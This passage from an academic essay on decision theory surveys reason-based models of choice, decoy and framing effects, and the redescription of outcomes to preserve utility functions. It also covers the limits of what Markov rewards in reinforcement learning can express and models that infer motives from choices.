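Bossert and Suzumura also show how to test for such an R when the norm is known. An option x matches y if the agent chose x from some menu on which the norm also permitted y. A suitable R exists if and only if, on every menu, the agent chooses each permitted option that matches all the permitted options on that menu. R need not be transitive, and they treat the transitive case separately. If the norm forbids nothing, this is the usual condition for explaining choices by a preference relation.

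The test is only as good as the modeller's evidence for the norm. If a modeller watches someone choose and then declares that, on each menu, the norm forbade everything the person didn't take, every choice function passes, including Tom's. The modeller therefore has to learn the norm from a source other than those choices, for instance by asking the guest's mother. N also doesn't record why an option is forbidden, so good manners and a superstition about last apples could produce the same pairs.

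### Four people at a fruit basket

In Dietrich and List's earlier theory, a reason was a property that an option either has or lacks, whatever else is on the menu. Being the last apple depends on the menu, so *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List 2016) assigns properties to pairs of an option and a context. A context includes the menu and may include the surroundings, such as background music or a default option. "Big" is an option property, because a big apple is big in every context. "The basket contains something with chocolate" is a context property, because it holds for every option in the basket or for none. "Not the last of its kind" is a relational property, because it depends on both the fruit and the basket.

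M(K) is the set of properties that motivate the agent in context K. She perceives each option as the bundle of those properties that it has in K, and chooses an option whose bundle is highest in a fixed ranking. This ranking serves as the weighing relation. M can differ between two contexts only if their context properties differ, so a modeller who claims that someone's motivation changed has to identify a difference that could have changed it.

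In Dietrich and List's main example, four people choose from baskets of fruit. Bonnie always takes one of the biggest pieces. Pauline politely avoids the last piece of any kind and considers size only after that. Coco will take any piece, but the smell of chocolate makes him hungry, and then he takes one of the biggest. William chooses as Pauline does unless he smells chocolate, in which case he chooses as Bonnie does.

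| Basket | Bonnie | Pauline | Coco | William |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small apples, one big banana | Banana | Apple | Anything | Apple |
| The same, plus a small chocolate-covered pear | Banana | Apple | Banana | Banana |
| One small apple, one big banana | Banana | Banana | Anything | Banana |

Pauline violates contraction consistency between the first basket and the third. She takes an apple when there are two, but if somebody removes the other one, she takes the banana. (Each piece is now the last of its kind, so she may as well have the bigger one.) The same properties motivate her throughout, namely size and politeness, and her ranking of bundles is

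{big, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium} > {small}.

The context changes whether it is polite to take the apple. Dietrich and List call motivation like hers context-related, because it involves properties that refer to the context.

William ranks bundles the same way as Pauline, but when he smells chocolate, politeness no longer motivates him. If somebody takes the pear out of the second basket, he switches from the banana to an apple. Dietrich and List call motivation context-variant when M itself changes, as it does for William and Coco. William's motivation is also context-related, since he sometimes cares about politeness.

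They associate context-related motivation with sophisticated forms of rationality, such as following norms. One of their examples is a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president have followed the proper procedure, and against it otherwise. The reform and its consequences are the same either way. They associate context-variant motivation with bounded rationality, which covers the shortcuts and lapses of real decision makers. But they don't claim that either association always holds.

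Observing choices alone is also not enough to tell the two kinds of motivation apart. Coco's choices could also be explained by supposing that size and the presence of chocolate always motivate him, but that he ranks bundles by size only if they include the presence of chocolate. Dietrich and List prove that any explanation with a changing M can be turned into an equivalent one with a constant M by adding context properties to M. William could be a weak-willed man who forgets his manners near chocolate, or he could hold the settled view that manners don't matter there. To decide between such explanations, Dietrich and List suggest asking people what they care about, measuring their physiological responses, or preferring the explanation with fewer and more stable motivating properties.

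Choices can contradict Dietrich and List's theory once the modeller has fixed a list of properties that might matter. The listed properties can explain an agent's choices if and only if those choices meet two conditions. First, if two options on the same menu have the same listed properties, she must choose both or neither. The second condition resembles Bossert and Suzumura's, with bundles of properties in place of permitted options. If the list contains properties as specific as "is the medium slice on the full plate", every choice function meets both conditions. Dietrich and List therefore want modellers to list only properties that could plausibly matter to someone.

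### Predicting the next basket

A preference order over familiar fruits doesn't predict choices involving an unfamiliar one. Properties can help because an unfamiliar fruit may combine properties already seen in others. Suppose an observer records the size and kind of each fruit and whether the basket contains chocolate. From Bonnie's choices, including a big banana over a small apple, he concludes that only size motivates her. Dietrich and List define three ways to predict her next choice.

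The cautious method applies only if the new basket offers the same bundles of recorded properties as an old one. It gives no prediction for a big apple and a small banana, because nobody has seen Bonnie choose between those. The semi-courageous method uses only the properties that motivate her, and it applies only if the new basket has the same context properties as an old one. Bonnie perceives both baskets as a choice between {big} and {small}, so this method predicts that she will take the big apple.

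Suppose Bonnie is choosing between a big apple and a small chocolate-covered pear, and the observer has never seen her near chocolate. The semi-courageous method doesn't apply, because the presence of chocolate is a new context property. The courageous method ignores context properties that haven't yet changed what motivates her. Because none has, it predicts the apple.

This is right for Bonnie, but the courageous method can make wrong predictions about William. He and Pauline make identical choices from every basket without chocolate. An observer who has seen William choose only from such baskets will predict that he stays polite when a basket contains chocolate.

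Dietrich and List prove that the courageous method is accurate if the explanation of the observed choices extends to the new contexts and no further context property changes what motivates the agent. The cautious method requires only that some explanation of this kind, perhaps a different one, covers all the agent's choices, old and new. Nobody can be sure that the courageous method's stronger assumption holds before seeing the new contexts, though it is more plausible if the observed contexts were numerous and varied. Dietrich and List report no data on how often people meet either method's assumptions.

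### Decoys and descriptions

Suppose someone is choosing between a job that pays £50,000 for 50 hours a week and one that pays £40,000 for 40 hours. She then gets a third offer, of £48,000 for 52 hours. The new job is worse than the first on both pay and hours, but it pays more than the second. She shouldn't choose it over the first, and on the standard theory it can't make the first job any better. Yet in 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding an option like this makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. This is called the attraction effect, and the third job is called a decoy.

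In 1989, Itamar Simonson described a related effect, in which people are more likely to choose an option when it becomes the middle one. Adding a fourth job, at £60,000 for 60 hours, might therefore also make people more likely to choose the first.

Dietrich and List see their model as developing an idea that Simonson put forward with Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in 1993. People facing a difficult choice often "seek and construct reasons" that resolve the conflict and justify what they choose. Someone torn between money and free time has no obvious reason to prefer either of the first two jobs. The decoy gives her one, because she can now say that the first job beats another offer on both pay and free time.

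The model can explain this in two ways. She may always care how many of the available options a job beats, which is a relational property, so her motivation is context-related. Or her motivation may be context-variant, because she cares about beating this particular decoy only when it is on offer, even though the first job had that property all along. Dietrich and List don't decide between these explanations.

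Their version of the effect is also simpler than the experimental one. They define it as a tendency to choose the option that beats the most others, whereas psychologists find in experiments that an option becomes more popular. In their model, each person has a fixed choice, or a fixed set of tied choices, for each context, so it can describe the people who switch to the first job but doesn't predict how many will.

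A change of description can have a similar effect even when the options stay the same. In Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 experiments, participants reversed their choice between two options after a slight change of wording. A choice between public-health programmes, for example, can depend on whether they are described by the number of lives saved or lost, although saving 200 of 600 people in danger is the same as losing 400. Dietrich and List suggest that such framing effects involve context-variant motivation. One description makes people attend to the survivors and the other to the dead, perhaps without their noticing.

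### What people learn from a menu or a description

People often learn something from the menu or the wording, though these explanations of decoys and framing assume that they don't. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1957 that diners may judge a restaurant by what is on its menu. Some psychologists have extended the point to descriptions and default options. For example, speakers are more likely to give a treatment's death rate if the treatment kills more patients than others do, and more likely to use a positive description if they think well of what they are describing.

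A patient who likes a treatment better when her doctor mentions "80% survival" rather than "20% mortality" may be drawing a sensible conclusion. She can infer from the first phrase that the treatment does well by comparison, or that the doctor favours it. Her reasons are the same under both descriptions, but her beliefs differ. Defaults can work in the same way. People who favour organ donation are more likely to make it the default, so the default is some evidence of what its designer would recommend.

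An experiment tested this explanation by asking participants to set salaries for applicants to a job that required an unfamiliar programming language. One applicant had written 10 programs in it, and the other had written 70 but had lower grades. Participants who saw both applicants offered more to the one with 70 programs, but when each participant saw only one, the applicant with 10 programs got the higher offers.

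Such a reversal may reflect what participants infer from the applicants they see, although psychologists generally treat it as irrational. Hardly anyone knows whether 10 programs in an unfamiliar language is a lot. When the experimenters asked participants how much experience a typical applicant has, the answers depended heavily on which applicants they had seen. The experimenters then gave these estimates as background information to new participants, who each saw only one applicant. The salaries these new participants offered showed the same reversal.

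The inferences were therefore enough to produce the reversal, although something else may also have influenced the first group. An experiment with the same design reproduced a framing effect, in which people rate a basketball player more highly after reading how many shots he made than after reading how many he missed. Inferences about what is normal on the market also explain at least part of the attraction effect. For example, someone who doesn't know what jobs usually pay may take the decoy as evidence that £50,000 for 50 hours is a good offer.

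An experimenter could separate this explanation from one based on attention by giving people the information in advance. Someone who already knows how many programs a typical applicant has written can't learn it from the list of applicants, and someone who knows that a coin toss decided between "survival" and "mortality" can't infer the doctor's opinion from the word. If the menu or the wording still changes their choice, inference can't explain the change. Inference can't explain the polite guest's choices either, since he can see all the slices and knows that the medium one stays the same size after the large one is gone.

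## Redescribing outcomes to keep the utility function

A defender of utility functions can still explain the polite guest's choices by treating "the medium slice, with a larger one left for the others" and "the medium slice, the largest on the plate" as different outcomes, one of which he likes better than the other. Describing outcomes in finer detail so that apparently inconsistent choices become consistent is called redescription. It is the strongest objection to thick models. Redescription always works, so no pattern of choices can require a thick model, but it has a drawback.

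### A utility function for any pattern of choices

Suppose a choice function c picks exactly one option, c(S), from each menu S. Let an outcome be a pair (x, S), meaning that the agent gets x when the menu is S, and define

> U(x, S) = 1 if x = c(S), and U(x, S) = 0 otherwise.

On any menu S, the only available outcome with a utility of 1 is the pair that contains c(S), so an agent who maximises U chooses c(S). The argument assumes nothing else about c, so it covers every choice function of this kind. It even covers Tom, who takes Cardiff when all three holidays are available but Bangkok when Amsterdam is sold out.

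| Menu | Utility of Amsterdam | Utility of Bangkok | Utility of Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Amsterdam, Bangkok | 0 | 1 | – |
| Amsterdam, Cardiff | 0 | – | 1 |
| Bangkok, Cardiff | – | 1 | 0 |

The drawback is that the theory no longer excludes any pattern of choices. There are 24 ways to choose one holiday from each of the four menus. Only six fit a ranking of the cities, so the ordinary theory excludes the other 18. With pairs as outcomes, all 24 maximise some utility function.

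Redescribing the outcomes also removes predictions. Normally, if Nia chooses Cardiff from the full menu, we can predict that she will also choose it when only Bangkok and Cardiff are on sale. We can't once Cardiff from the full menu and Cardiff from a menu of two are separate outcomes, because the utility of one implies nothing about the utility of the other. U doesn't explain the choices either. Its values come from those choices, so "Tom took Bangkok because it had a utility of 1" only restates that he took it.

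The claim that an agent maximises utility therefore implies nothing about its choices unless we restrict what counts as an outcome. This matters for forecasts about AI, which often rest on the assumption that advanced systems will maximise expected utility. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) judge such analyses to be only weakly informative about how AI systems will behave.

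Thick models face the same problem, as Dietrich and List acknowledge in *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017) when they apply their model to moral theories. So both sides need to restrict which features can distinguish outcomes. The defender of utility functions can adopt a modest restriction and distinguish slices only by their size and by whether they are the largest on the plate. Her theory then makes predictions about new plates, but she needs a reason to include whether a slice is the largest and leave out, say, the number of slices.

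### Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart

John Broome offered such a ground in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle. They don't if home is really two outcomes:

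> home without having turned down the mountains ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home after turning down the mountains.

The traveller in the money pump, who paid to swap tickets until she was back where she started, could defend herself in the same way. She might argue that "Amsterdam when I could have had Bangkok" is a different outcome from "Amsterdam when I could have had Cardiff". If everyone may use this defence, transitivity rules out no choices. Broome's rule is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational for Maurice to mind being a coward, his two stays at home are different outcomes. Tom's trip to Cardiff counts as the same outcome whether or not Amsterdam is sold out, and his choices remain inconsistent, unless he can point to something that makes Cardiff worse when Amsterdam is sold out.

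The rule brings reasons back into the theory, because applying it requires a view about which differences justify a preference. Neither a preference order nor a utility function contains such a view. Broome accepted this and concluded that rationality restricts what people may prefer, in addition to requiring their preferences to be consistent, a conclusion many decision theorists had wanted to avoid.

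They could instead distinguish outcomes wherever the agent actually has a preference between them, reasonable or not. But Maurice can never choose between his two stays at home, because one is possible only when the mountains are on offer and the other only when they aren't. An observer therefore has to ask him which he prefers or infer it from the apparent cycle. If the cycle alone is enough evidence, any inconsistency can be explained away by redescribing the outcomes.

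Broome's rule is also too strict for someone who only wants to predict behaviour. A guest who leaves the last apple out of superstition may have no good reason to care that it is the last, but a model that ignores her superstition will get her choices wrong. A predictive model therefore has to distinguish outcomes by the agent's motivating reasons, whereas a theory of rational choice has to distinguish them by her normative reasons. In both cases, the modeller has to identify the relevant reasons before assigning any utilities, a step that Dietrich and List's model makes explicit.

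### Turning moral theories into consequentialism

Under a consequentialist moral theory, an act is permissible if no available act has better consequences. Moral philosophers "consequentialise" a theory that seems to be of another kind by finding a ranking of consequences that yields the same verdicts. Jamie Dreier (1993, 2011) and Douglas Portmore (2007) argued that this is possible for every plausible moral theory, given a broad enough notion of consequences. The description of an act's consequences can include whatever the other theory treats as morally important, such as a broken promise.

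In Bernard Williams's story of Jim, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine if Jim kills one. Jim must accept under a theory that only minimises deaths, but he must refuse under a theory that forbids killing but not standing by. A ranking of outcomes can reproduce the second verdict by placing "Jim kills one" below "the captain kills ten", but the notion of an outcome must then be broad enough to include who does the killing.

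But the same ranking can't work for everyone. Suppose Jim must either kill one person or leave the captain to kill one. Under the prohibition, Jim must not kill, so the ranking has to put "the captain kills one" above "Jim kills one". If the captain faces the same two outcomes, he must not kill either, so the order has to be reversed. Dreier lets the ranking vary from agent to agent and still calls the result consequentialism.

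Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the method has formal limits. He divided consequentialism into three conditions and described moral theories that violate each. One condition, agent neutrality, requires the same ranking of outcomes for everyone, which the ban on killing violates. Another excludes moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. The third, which Brown called dominance, restricts how an act's rightness or wrongness can depend on the other options available.

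Satisficing utilitarianism, which both Brown and Dreier discuss, shows why verdicts of this last kind cause trouble. Under one version, an act is permissible if it produces at least 80 per cent as much welfare as every alternative. Suppose three acts produce 100, 85 and 70 units. When only the 100 and the 85 are available, both are permissible, so they must tie in the ranking. The 85 and the 70 must also tie, since 80 per cent of 85 is 68. If ties are transitive, the 100 and the 70 tie as well. But when only those two are available, the 70 is impermissible.

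Brown and Dreier disagree less about which redescriptions are possible than about which should be called consequentialist. Dietrich and List prove, by a construction like the one for Tom, that any theory can be consequentialised if the whole context may be built into the options, but they consider the resulting ranking uninformative. Under their own stricter definition, a theory is consequentialist if the only properties that matter, in any context, are ones that an option has regardless of the context. The rule of etiquette about the largest slice fails this test. Dreier and Portmore claim only that plausible theories can take a consequentialist form, but Dietrich and List see nothing implausible in the etiquette rule.

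One of their examples shows a disciplined redescription. Someone can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose these options produce 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 units of welfare, respectively. Many people would choose to help the 10,000 over the one and the billions over the 10,000, but the one over the billions. These choices appear to form a cycle, and the philosopher Larry Temkin has used such cases to argue that "better than" is not transitive.

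Dietrich and List add the property of being disrespectful, which an option has if somebody loses far more by it than anybody would lose by some available alternative. Helping the billions is disrespectful if the dying person could have been cured instead, but not otherwise. A single transitive ranking then yields all three choices. In this ranking, every respectful option is above every disrespectful one, and options within each group are ordered by welfare. Like cowardice in Maurice's case, disrespectfulness makes an option's description depend on the available alternatives, and it also has implications for cases outside the example.

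Dietrich and List are mainly interested in theories that recommend the same acts for different reasons. Ethical egoism, the view that each person should pursue their own good, fits their model in two ways. In one version, Jim's welfare matters when Jim chooses, and the captain's welfare matters when the captain chooses. In the other, the same property always matters, namely the welfare of whoever is choosing. The two versions always recommend the same acts. Coco's choices from the fruit baskets could similarly be explained in two ways.

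Dreier thinks it matters little which of two theories is true if their verdicts are identical. Dietrich and List compare this to the view that a scientific theory only has to fit the observations. They think anyone who takes moral reasons seriously should want a theory to give the right explanation as well. If two theories agree in every possible case, no decision depends on which of them is true. But people have to extend their views from settled cases to new ones, and two explanations that fit the settled cases may give different answers in the new ones.

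### What a reward on states can express

In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems, researchers can say precisely what a numerical reward can express. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, moves to the next state and receives a reward. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest state and action. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, maximising an expected sum of rewards covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

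If a task is defined as one policy that the designer wants, the designer can again use ones and zeros, giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes in its current state and 0 otherwise. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the problem rather trivial on this definition, and they mainly treat a task as an ordering of all policies. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

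In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. They proved that some tasks of each kind cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Their counterexample has two states and two actions, such as a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button each time it enters one. A policy is acceptable if the robot presses different colours in the two rooms.

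Let a(red) and a(blue) be the rewards for the two buttons in the first room, and b(red) and b(blue) those in the second. Each round then contributes the first room's reward plus γ times the second's. Red followed by blue is acceptable and red followed by red is not, so

> a(red) + γb(blue) > a(red) + γb(red), and therefore b(blue) > b(red).

Blue followed by red is acceptable and blue followed by blue is not, so

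> a(blue) + γb(red) > a(blue) + γb(blue), and therefore b(red) > b(blue).

These contradict each other. John Horty's example of a runner raises the same problem for additive weights, since she ought to run if it is both hot and wet, or neither, but not if it is only one of these. Rewards add up over time as weights add up over reasons, and in both sums, the value of one part cannot depend on another.

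The task isn't especially contrived. Abel and colleagues found that no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position. They also randomly generated sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. An efficient algorithm finds a reward for a given task or shows that none exists.

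The theorem doesn't apply to every environment. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates it as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. This version is stronger than the original and fails when there is only one state, because the designer can then reward the acceptable actions.

### Adding the past to the state

The robot's task becomes easy if the state includes the last button it pressed. The designer then rewards it for pressing the other colour. This is a small redescription, and the robot can still apply what it learns in one round to the next.

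Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when such additions are necessary. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that have histories as prizes. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, the fifth requires that for any first step t and any two continuations A and B,

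> u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where the discount γ(t) may depend on the step but lies between 0 and 1. An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations or remove it, but never reverse it. The button task violates this condition, because pressing blue in the second room is better after red and worse after blue.

Without the fifth condition, a reward can still be defined, but it depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. The rewards then add up to the utility of the complete history, and the reward hypothesis holds trivially. But the agent, or whoever rewards it, may need a perfect memory. After 20 presses of two buttons, there are more than a million possible histories. If each is a separate state, no state recurs, and the agent can't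 learn from experience unless it has some way to tell which histories are alike. A designer who adds only the last button pressed to the state has to decide that this is the part of the past that matters.

This construction is less permissive than the one for Tom, because the preferences still have to meet the four original conditions. Some reasonable goals don't meet them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that a state can absorb priorities that change with context, but argues that limits on risk, such as a "survival budget" when gathering food, are different.

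Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible on average while keeping its risk of death to at most 10 per cent. It prefers plan A, with 10 kilos and a risk of 10 per cent, to plan B, with 12 kilos and a risk of 20 per cent. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether it carries out its plan or stays in its burrow, with no food and no risk. It can then expect 5 kilos at a risk of 5 per cent with plan A, or 6 kilos at a risk of 10 per cent with plan B. Plan B is now within the limit, so the animal prefers it.

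This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which such a goal violates continuity. Letting the reward depend on more of the history doesn't help, because any reward defined on histories still ranks plans by expected utility. Someone could restore independence by counting "12 kilos from a plan that was too risky" as a separate outcome. But if the description of an outcome may include the whole lottery it came from, independence rules out no preferences, just as transitivity rules out none once the description includes the menu of options.

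Skalse and Abate obtained a related result for agents with several rewards. A single Markov reward can reproduce an ordering of policies based on these rewards only if a weighted sum of them does. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot represent giving one reward strict priority over another, maximising the lowest reward, or counting how many rewards reach a threshold. Nor can it represent the strict priority of Nia's family rule over enjoyment, because policies that act at random work like lotteries, where no finite bonus can replace the rule. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) presents an axiomatic framework for decision processes with strict priorities.

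Skalse and Abate also describe modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". They prove that Markov rewards typically can't express these tasks either. Modal tasks resemble Sen's case of the reader who refuses the government newspaper once the others are banned, because the unchosen options matter in both. A history records what happened, so a designer who wants the agent to respond to lost opportunities has to represent those opportunities separately.

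Several other ways of specifying goals can express more than a Markov reward. Abel and Ho's list includes constraints, strict priorities and formulas of temporal logic, which describe what should happen over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend temporal logic for similar reasons. Some of these methods make it harder to compute good policies than others, and ease of computation is one of the main attractions of Markov rewards.

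Abel and Ho also explain why the way an agent represents a goal can matter even when two representations agree on all behaviour. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" may amount to much the same thing, but it is easier to plan a dish than to plan which restaurants to avoid. The representation also matters when an agent combines goals. They imagine a rat that knows the best route to a big cheese and a small blue one, and the best route to the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may take it straight to the big cheese, so that it misses both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route, which it can't do if it has stored only the two routes.

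## What choices can reveal about reasons

A utility function can fit any choices if outcomes are described finely enough, whereas the weakness of a thick model is that it may contain parts no choice could confirm. Gwen, Huw and Mair give different reasons for Nia's trip, but her choices can't show which of them is right until the match is cancelled or the party moves. A sceptic may conclude that an observer can know only the ranking. Several economists have therefore added structure to the ranking, then proved which choices the larger model excludes and what the remaining choices imply about its parts.

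### Several rankings

One way to add structure is to give the agent several rankings and let her use different ones on different menus. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, count a set of rankings as an explanation if, on every menu, the chosen option is the highest-ranked one available in at least one of them. They prove that n − 1 rankings are always enough for n options.

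The proof starts with an option b that the agent doesn't choose from the full menu. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If she chooses something other than b from a menu, the ranking headed by her choice explains it. If she chooses b, the menu must lack some other option, since she doesn't choose b from the full menu. The ranking headed by that missing option then explains her choice, because b is the best of the options that remain.

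For Tom, who never chooses Amsterdam, this gives two rankings:

- Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff
- Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok

The second ranking explains his choice of Cardiff from the full menu, and the first explains why he takes Bangkok when Amsterdam has sold out. Two rankings can also explain any other pattern of choices among three holidays, so with three options the model rules none out.

Kalai and his co-authors judge an explanation by how few rankings it needs. As the number of options, n, grows, the share of choice functions that can be explained by fewer than n − 1 rankings tends to zero. So if two rankings can explain someone's choices among 50 options, those choices are strikingly regular.

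But the number of rankings is a poor guide to the number of motives. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice follows one simple rule, yet explaining her choices takes four rankings for 16 slices, and log₂ n (rounded up) for n slices. A donor with two motives may need only one ranking. Suppose she gives to the most deserving charity if at least one is deserving enough, and otherwise to the one with the best parties. A single ranking yields the same choices if it lists the charities that are deserving enough first, in order of merit, and then the rest, in order of how good their parties are. Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude and agree with Sen that a modeller who knows the agent's motives should include them in the model.

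### One criterion and then another

Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, study an agent who applies two criteria in a fixed order. She first eliminates every option that another available option beats on the first criterion, then uses the second to choose from the shortlist. The first criterion needn't compare every pair of options.

In the main example, a commuter has three routes to work, A, B and C, and considers traffic before length. Route B has less traffic than route C, but she finds it hard to compare the traffic on A with that on either B or C. C is the shortest route and B is the longest.

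| Open routes | Eliminated for traffic | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | None | A |
| B and C | C | B |
| A and C | None | C |
| A, B and C | C | A |

She takes route A over B, B over C and C over A. No ranking of the routes fits these choices, although they can be ranked by traffic or by length.

Manzini and Mariotti proved that choices fit some pair of criteria if and only if they meet two conditions. The first, expansion, requires that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when the menus are combined. The second is a weakened form of the standard consistency condition. Suppose a diner chooses steak when the only alternative is fish, and still chooses steak when a long list of pizzas is added. She must then not choose fish when only some of those pizzas are added, because if she found no reason in the full list to reject steak in favour of fish, she can't find one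 in part of it.

A commuter who chooses B over A and B over C, but takes A when all three routes are open, would refute the model. Neither A nor C can eliminate B on either criterion, so B should also be chosen from the full menu. Tom's choices have this form, with Bangkok as B, and so do the polite guest's, with the small slice as B. Of the 24 possible patterns of choice among three options, six fit a ranking, six more are cycles that shortlisting can explain, and the model excludes the other twelve.

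Cycles are common in experiments. Manzini and Mariotti cite one in which 64 per cent of participants had at least one cycle among three options. They also cite a study of grey jays that had to go down a tube to fetch raisins. Every bird preferred one raisin at 28 centimetres to two at 42, and two at 42 to three at 56, but none preferred the one raisin to the three. These results are stronger evidence against a single ranking than for shortlisting. With three options, the shortlisting model can accommodate a cycle whatever the agent chooses from the full menu, so a serious test needs more options.

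Even if choices fit the model, they may not determine the criteria. Dutta and Horan (2013), in *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, worked out what an observer can infer. The commuter takes C when only A and C are open, but A when B is open too. Because adding B made her switch from C to A rather than to B, B must beat C on the first criterion. C must beat A on the second criterion, because if it beat A on the first, it would have eliminated A from the full menu.

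That leaves the comparison between A and B, which could belong to either criterion. Manzini and Mariotti pointed out this ambiguity in an earlier version of their paper, *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (2005). It can be resolved if we know that the first criterion is the amount of traffic. If A had less traffic than B, and B less than C, then A would have less than C, and she would never take C when A was open. So A must beat B on length. But this argument relies on knowing what the criterion measures, which the choices alone don't show.

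Choices that fit a single ranking reveal even less. Dutta and Horan show that the ranking's pairwise comparisons can be divided between the two criteria in any way without changing a single choice. Nia's ranking of three holidays contains three comparisons, so there are eight ways to divide them. An observer learns about someone's criteria mainly when those criteria conflict.

### Ticking off properties

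A flat hunter wants a garden, a station nearby and a quiet street, in that order of importance. If any flat has a garden, she discards those without one. She then does the same for the station and the street. Psychologists and marketing researchers have proposed procedures like this as alternatives to utility maximisation. In *A million answers to twenty questions*, Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) show that choosing by such a procedure is nearly equivalent to maximising utility.

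We can see why by giving a flat 4 points for a garden, 2 for the station and 1 for the quiet street. Each property is worth more than all the later ones together, so the flat with the most points is the one she chooses with the checklist. The flat hunter therefore maximises a utility function, even though she never adds up points. The procedure is also quick, because each extra property doubles the number of kinds of flat she can tell apart. With twenty properties she can distinguish 1,048,576 kinds, which explains the paper's title.

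The flat hunter's choices never cycle, although she eliminates options in stages as the commuter does. Whether a flat has a garden doesn't depend on which other flats are available, whereas a route fails the traffic test only if a better one is open. Her final choices therefore can't show whether she used a checklist or weighed everything at once. To find out, an observer would have to watch her search, for instance by recording which details she reads first.

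### Options the agent can't justify or doesn't notice

Other models keep a single ranking but limit the options the agent applies it to. In *Rationalization* (Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni, 2013), the agent chooses the option she likes best among those she can justify to herself. She can justify an option if it is best according to at least one rationale she accepts.

In their example, Dee would rather see a film than work, and would rather work than visit a relative in hospital. According to one story, her work is urgent and she should do it. According to another, it can wait, and the hospital comes first, the film second and work last. If she has to choose between work and the film, she can use the second story to justify seeing the film. If she could also go to the hospital, neither story would justify the film, so she would work, because she prefers that to the visit.

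These stories imply that whatever Dee can justify on a large menu, she can also justify on a smaller one. Suppose she takes y from a large menu, but x from a smaller menu that still includes y. She could have justified y both times, so she must prefer x to y. The model fails if such inferences form a cycle. A cycle requires at least four options, since any choices among three fit the model.

Cherepanov and his co-authors apply this to a 1979 experiment by Melvin Snyder and colleagues. Participants could watch a film alone or with someone in a wheelchair. They tended to choose company when the film was the same either way, and to sit alone when the films differed. The usual interpretation is that they wanted to avoid the disabled person and that a different film gave them an excuse.

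Choices alone don't establish that someone dislikes a disabled person's company, even if she prefers the first film when watching alone. Suppose she would choose the first film with the disabled person over the first film alone, but would choose the second film alone over the first with the disabled person, and also from all three options. She may dislike the company, or she may like it but be unable to justify choosing it when the second film is available. To rule out the latter, the researcher has to assume that she could have justified joining the disabled person even when the films differed. Cherepanov and colleagues note that decision theorists usually avoid such assumptions, although intuitive conclusions about people's motives may depend on them.

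An agent may also pass over an option because she hasn't noticed it. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay 2012) combines a ranking with an "attention filter". The basic assumption, as Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) explain, is that removing an option the agent doesn't notice leaves her choice unchanged. So if she chooses x from a menu, and removing y changes her choice, she must have noticed y and preferred x to it. Her choices refute the model if they imply in this way that she prefers x to y and also y to x. Refuting the model again requires at least four options.

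The models draw different conclusions from Tom's choices.

| Model | Do Tom's choices fit? | What they imply about his preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Several rankings | Yes, with two | Nothing definite |
| Shortlisting | No | – |
| Justifiable options | Yes | He prefers Bangkok to Cardiff |
| Limited attention | Yes | He prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam |

On the third model, Tom can't justify Bangkok when all three holidays are on sale. On the fourth, he may have overlooked Bangkok on the full menu, or he may like Cardiff best and have overlooked it on the menu of two. Someone who wants to sell Tom the holiday he would enjoy most needs to know which model is right, but his four choices don't show which one is.

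A model can also fit a person's choices and still be wrong about his preferences. The polite guest's choices fit both the third and fourth models. Under the third, his choices imply that he prefers the small slice to the medium one, and under the fourth, that he prefers the medium to the large. Both are false, because he wants as much cake as he can get. Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge this kind of exception, using Sen's example of a person who is too polite to take the most comfortable chair. He can justify taking the second most comfortable chair only when the best one is also available, which contradicts their assumption about smaller menus.

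### Telling goals from errors

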